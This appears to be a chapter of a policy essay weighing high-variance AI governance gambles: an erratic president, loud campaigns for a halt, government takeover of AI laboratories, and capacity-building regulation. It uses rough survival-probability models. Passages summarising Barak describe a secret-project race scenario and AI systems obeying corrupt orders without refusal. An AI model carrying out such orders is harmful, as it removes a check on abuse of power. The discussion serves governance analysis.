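Before the 2024 election, a group of volunteers, many from AI safety circles, published a forum post comparing Trump and Kamala Harris on traits that would matter in a president in office when AGI arrived. They preferred Trump for his willingness to do unusual things and push projects past bureaucracy, as with the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines. They preferred Harris for her caution, competence, respect for democratic norms and openness to advisers who worry about AI. They wrote that Trump might come to take the danger seriously, but that his position seemed "higher variance" and it was unclear whether he would act reasonably if he did.

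They guessed that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving before 2032. If it did, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2032 at 30% under Harris and 35% under Trump. On these numbers, electing Harris would reduce the overall risk by 1.25 percentage points. They called the numbers extremely rough and made up.

Their guesses are averages and don't measure the spread of possible outcomes. A 35% chance of catastrophe could mean that Trump would definitely leave the risk at 35%, or that he was equally likely to leave it at 10% or 60%. An advocate who cares only about survival should treat the two cases alike, unless she could find out whether the risk would be 10% or 60% in time to respond.

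The guesses also imply a 70% chance of survival under Harris if AGI arrived, which is far too high to justify a desperate gamble. If an unpredictable president is equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and handling it badly leaves a 50% chance of survival, handling it well would have to leave more than 90% to make him the better choice. A pessimist might instead expect a 5% chance of survival under the predictable president and 2% if the unpredictable one handles AI badly. Handling it well would then need to leave only a little more than 8%.

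An economist on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump administration, argued the opposite, that Trump's AI policy would be better on average. He expected interest groups to turn a Democratic administration's attention to issues such as bias, and thought Republicans could act on principle before any lobby asked them to. He also said that the people planning for Trump's return took AGI and its risks seriously. He and the volunteers disagreed about the average, and neither side estimated the spread.

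A reader of the case for Harris suggested that a weaker democracy might help humanity survive, because an autocratic government needs to convince fewer people before it can stop AI development. But such a government could also speed up development more easily. Concentrating the decision widens the range of outcomes, and whether it improves the average depends on what the people in charge believe.

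#### What the record shows

The volunteers correctly expected Trump to revoke Biden's AI order. But the sudden order against Anthropic's models and his shifting policy on chip exports to China support their view that he is unpredictable.

We can't tell from the record whether the volunteers' estimates of 30% and 35% were right. Nobody can observe a Harris presidency, and surviving Trump's term would be little evidence for one estimate over the other, since both imply that survival is more likely than catastrophe even if AGI arrives. Frequent reversals are less dangerous than one lasting mistake, as the earlier example of the erratic official showed.

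The case for an unpredictable leader therefore depends on how bad the default outcome is and how much of the damage he does would outlast him. A successor can reissue an executive order, and voters have already given the other party control of Congress. It would be much harder to recover advanced chips after delivery or rebuild an agency whose experts have left. An advocate who expects advanced AI in 20 years should give most weight to decisions that would be hard to reverse, while one who expects it in three should give more weight to how the leader would respond to an emergency.

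### Campaigning loudly for a halt

A campaign for a halt can increase variance even though an effective halt would reduce it. The campaign might lead to a halt or achieve nothing. It might also convince officials that AI is extremely powerful without convincing them that nobody can control it, in which case they may try to build it first.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that warnings about AI have already backfired. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked leading advocates whether their warnings might speed up the research they feared. They agreed that this was entirely plausible but gave no argument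 that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

He expects the US government to react as the entrepreneurs did. He thinks that whenever officials in the past hundred years became convinced that a new technology was important, they developed it for military use. He predicts that if campaigners persuade officials that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, the government will start a military programme rather than halt development.

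Warnings inspired some of the people who founded and funded the leading AI companies, but this history doesn't show how much later powerful AI would have arrived without them, since other researchers and chip makers were also advancing the technology. The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. An entrepreneur who learns that superintelligence may be possible can start a company, whereas most voters can only put pressure on politicians. Officials with military budgets are more like the entrepreneur, so Landau-Taylor's argument is stronger against private lobbying than against public campaigning.

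His prediction had not come true almost two years later. By December 2026 the US government had neither halted AI development nor taken it over for the military, and Congress was discussing bills closer to what the campaigners wanted. But the government was still competing with China, so a later military programme remains possible.

#### How much to tell governments

In a forum debate, one participant argued that leaving out extinction would make a campaign backfire. In this view, officials who hear only about cyberattacks and biological weapons will think of AI as a gun that also produces money, so they will try to keep it from criminals while investing heavily in it themselves. They will have no reason to give it up unless somebody explains that it could turn on its owner.

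Another participant doubted that any government would take drastic action on purely theoretical grounds. But he expected early warnings to be useful later, because officials who already understood the danger would respond more coherently to a serious accident. He also objected to planning only for the case where AI suddenly becomes uncontrollable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI surpasses humans gradually and a 20% chance that it does so suddenly. A plan that works half the time in the gradual case and never in the sudden one succeeds 40% of the time overall, compared with 5% for a plan that has a 5% chance of working in either case.

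Campaigners have more opportunities in the gradual case, because they can explain each accident as it happens. But if they call every accident the last warning, the public may stop listening.

#### What a halt would cover

A vague demand for a halt widens the range of possible results, because officials can choose what to halt. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, lists six possible targets in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*: training larger models, improving existing ones, doing any AI research, doing research that makes models more capable, expanding the use of models, and running them at all.

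Barak thinks the most convincing argument for a pause is that safety research could catch up. He is less sure that society would use the time to adapt, since governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow to respond to climate change. A pause might also fail to reduce competition. If companies could still sell their existing models, they might fight harder for customers before the pause ended.

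Inspectors enforcing a pause may also struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and a company might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Intrusive inspections could concentrate power, and a pause could protect the leading companies from competitors. Barak still thinks governments should study verification and consider a verified pause.

#### When a campaign is worth the risk

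The earlier model shows how much a campaign could worsen government action before it did more harm than good. Suppose a campaign doubles the yearly chance of intervention from 5% to 10%. It makes governments act sooner but perhaps less wisely. Without the campaign, humanity has an 80% chance of survival if governments intervene and a 10% chance if they don't.

| Years left | Default chance of survival without the campaign | Survival after intervention that the campaign needs |
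|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | More than 47% |
| 20 | 55% | More than 61% |

When time is short, a campaign can therefore be worthwhile even if it provokes clumsier government action than would be acceptable if there were more time. If it mainly provokes a race, it makes survival less likely whether time is short or long.

Landau-Taylor also denies that delay would help. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so a delay of five or ten years could leave a worse government in charge when AGI arrives. He would rather improve government, universities and companies than try to change the date. The decline he describes would weaken the case for delay, but would have to be steep to overturn it. Suppose the chance of survival after an intervention starts at 80% and falls by two percentage points for each year governments wait. With a 5% yearly chance of intervention, the default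 chance of survival would still be 45% with 20 years left, compared with 20% with three.

Public opinion gives only indirect evidence about whether campaigns backfire. The summer's incidents may have caused more of the alarm in the September poll than any campaign did, and the poll can't show whether alarmed officials prefer to stop AI or to control it. Campaigners could test whether campaigns backfire by briefing a randomly chosen half of legislators' offices and comparing what the two halves later propose.

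Campaigners who are ignored can try again after the next accident, but they may be unable to undo a military race, because each government will cite its rival's programme as a reason to continue its own. The case for a loud campaign depends mainly on whether officials who come to fear AI will restrain their own country's developers too.

### Taking over the laboratories

Officials who think AI is too dangerous for private companies may decide to develop it themselves. *Radical Optionality* discusses a 2024 proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thought the US government would eventually have to stop private companies from working on transformative AI and run its own effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

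Supporters of a single project mostly cite national security. The economist who favoured Trump in 2024 wrote that if the first country to reach AGI has even a modest chance of gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals, that country should be the United States, not China. A single project could also end the race among American companies and guard model weights more closely.

Barak argues that if greater computing power brings greater intelligence, defenders with far more computing power than attackers could predict their opponents' plans and find better strategies. Supporters could use this to argue for putting the country's best chips under one authority. Barak himself wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead but warns against restricting advanced AI to a chosen few.

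#### Fewer gambles, but larger ones

A takeover would replace several independent decisions with one. In the earlier example, five companies that each take a 10% risk of irreversible disaster create a 41% risk overall. A single government project with a 10% risk would be much safer.

The advantage could disappear if the takeover provoked a rival state into starting its own project. Two projects with a 10% risk each would create a combined risk of 19%, still well below the five companies' 41%. But if secrecy and haste raised each project's risk above about 23%, the takeover would have increased the total risk, even though fewer organisations were taking risks.

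Barak describes how this could happen. AI takes people's jobs and becomes unpopular, and then terrorists use it in a serious but limited attack. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public. The most advanced systems remain in laboratories and national security agencies, while rumours spread about what they can do. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

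Barak offers this as a rough outline of one possible disaster, not a forecast. The government would only have to restrict who can use the laboratories' best systems, not own the laboratories. Constantin's reporting on the White House's role in choosing who could use restricted models suggests that part of the scenario is already plausible.

#### Secrecy and obedience

A secret project would also make mistakes harder to notice, because it would lack the millions of users who can spot a public model behaving strangely. Barak argues that national security and training its own successor are among the riskiest uses of AI. Secrecy does reduce some risks, however, because a public model is open to more attacks.

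AI systems could also remove a check on governments. Officials who receive a corrupt order can refuse, resign or tell a journalist, but Barak fears that AI systems would simply carry it out. He thinks training them to resist would not solve the problem, because a system in a classified facility may know too little to recognise a power grab, and military users will want systems that rarely refuse. He would rather give the press and the bodies that oversee government strong AI systems of their own, which a strict state monopoly would make difficult.

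Landau-Taylor's pessimism about institutions applies here too. If the government is becoming less competent, concentrating the most difficult research in government will probably make the average outcome worse as well as widen the range of outcomes.

#### Whether a takeover can end

Governments have sometimes given back what they took over. The US government took control of the railways during the First World War and returned them to their owners in 1920. A forum commenter used this example to argue that war makes drastic measures politically possible.

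AI laboratories would be harder to return than railways, because officials who came to depend on secret AI systems to monitor opponents or write military plans might have both the motive and the means to keep them. Legislators could reduce this danger by setting an end date for the project, requiring a new vote to extend it, and giving courts and congressional committees access to it. An executive order issued after an attack would probably contain none of these safeguards.

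A takeover is easiest to defend if the government intends to slow development and can persuade its rivals to do the same. It is hardest to defend if the government wants to beat those rivals, because its project would take many of the same risks as the companies with less outside scrutiny. Someone who supports a takeover because companies are reckless should therefore ask what the government would do differently.

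### Building capacity while regulating little

*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts with all three proposals. Bullock (2026) summarises their idea as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while building governments' capacity to regulate transformative AI competently if it arrives. The aim is to keep as many choices open as possible.

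Their plan includes:

- reporting rules that help officials learn about advanced models;
- protection for employees who report dangers to the government;
- channels for sharing information with allies;
- legal definitions that regulators can update quickly;
- government capacity to test models before release, through voluntary and mandatory programmes;
- voluntary security standards to prevent the theft of model weights.

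Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on companies. They reject leaving safety to the market, because competition encourages companies to hurry and because companies don't bear all the harm from a national disaster. They also reject strict precautionary rules, which could drive developers abroad and are hard to design when the risks are uncertain.

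#### Why time matters

Funding AI testers should raise the average outcome without adding much variance. Testers can help a government decide whether to halt a model, license it or leave it alone, and most of the money is wasted only if the danger never appears.

But training staff and building institutions takes time. Winter and Bullock therefore argue for starting early, warning that governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will probably act too late. Critics can object to the plan for the same reason, since the new capacity may not be ready before dangerous systems arrive.

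Suppose governments have a 5% chance of intervening each year, and humanity has a 50% chance of survival if they do and 10% if they don't. Building capacity takes four years and doesn't change these odds until it is complete. After that, the yearly chance of intervention rises to 10%, and the chance of survival if governments intervene rises to 80%.

| Years left | Survival without new capacity | Survival with new capacity |
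|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 19% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |

Building capacity helps enough to make the 30% gamble a mistake if ten years are left, but it neither helps nor harms if only three are left.

This calculation assumes that governments can still act in an emergency while they regulate little in the meantime. If politicians treated the programme as an excuse to do nothing for the first four years, the chance of survival would fall from 16% to 10% with three years left, and from 19% to 17% with five. With ten years left, it would still rise to 43%. A government that adopts the plan should therefore keep emergency powers available while it hires and trains its staff. It should also begin with the measures that work fastest, such as confidential reporting channels for employees.

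#### Objections to the plan

The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, also discusses the concerns that the approach may be too convenient for industry and that politicians may lack the will to carry it out. Both matter because the plan benefits companies now and obliges governments to act later. Legislators could reduce the problem by funding the new institutions in the same law that postpones strict rules.

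A reader of AI Frontiers, the newsletter that published Bullock's summary, doubted that agencies could build an expert staff when the president can fire anyone in them. Such control also means that a more capable agency can increase variance, because the choice of president matters more unless courts and legislators can check how officials use the agency. A sensible president could use its flexible powers to respond quickly and precisely, while an erratic one could use them to punish critics or help friends.

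Pessimists have a more basic disagreement with the plan, because Winter and Bullock assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. Someone who expects doom by default will see little reason to let development continue while governments prepare. But a pessimist who wants a halt also needs inspectors, testers and secure reporting channels to enforce it. Pessimists and optimists can therefore support most of the programme while disagreeing about what to restrict in the meantime.

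The case for building capacity first is strong if governments probably have a decade to finish the work, but weak as a complete strategy if they have three years. Even with three years, building capacity would compete with a halt or an emergency order only if it used up money, staff or political support that those measures needed.

### Signs that a gamble is merely harmful

A proposal described as high-variance deserves particular suspicion if any of these is true:

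- Its supporters can't describe the good outcome or explain how the proposal would produce it. "Shaking things up" isn't an explanation.
- The best realistic result is only slightly better than the default, while the worst is far worse.
- Supporters count a short delay as success but can't say how anyone would use the time.
- The proposal removes the people or evidence needed to correct it, for example by dismissing expert staff or ending incident reports.
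- The argument relies on a probability of doom that assumes governments will do nothing.
- Supporters have called earlier decisions the last chance, and more chances followed.
- The people proposing the gamble would benefit from success, while others would bear most of the cost of failure.
- A less risky policy could produce the same benefit. If an unpredictable official's main attraction is that he might impose licensing, an advocate should first find out whether a licensing bill could pass without him.
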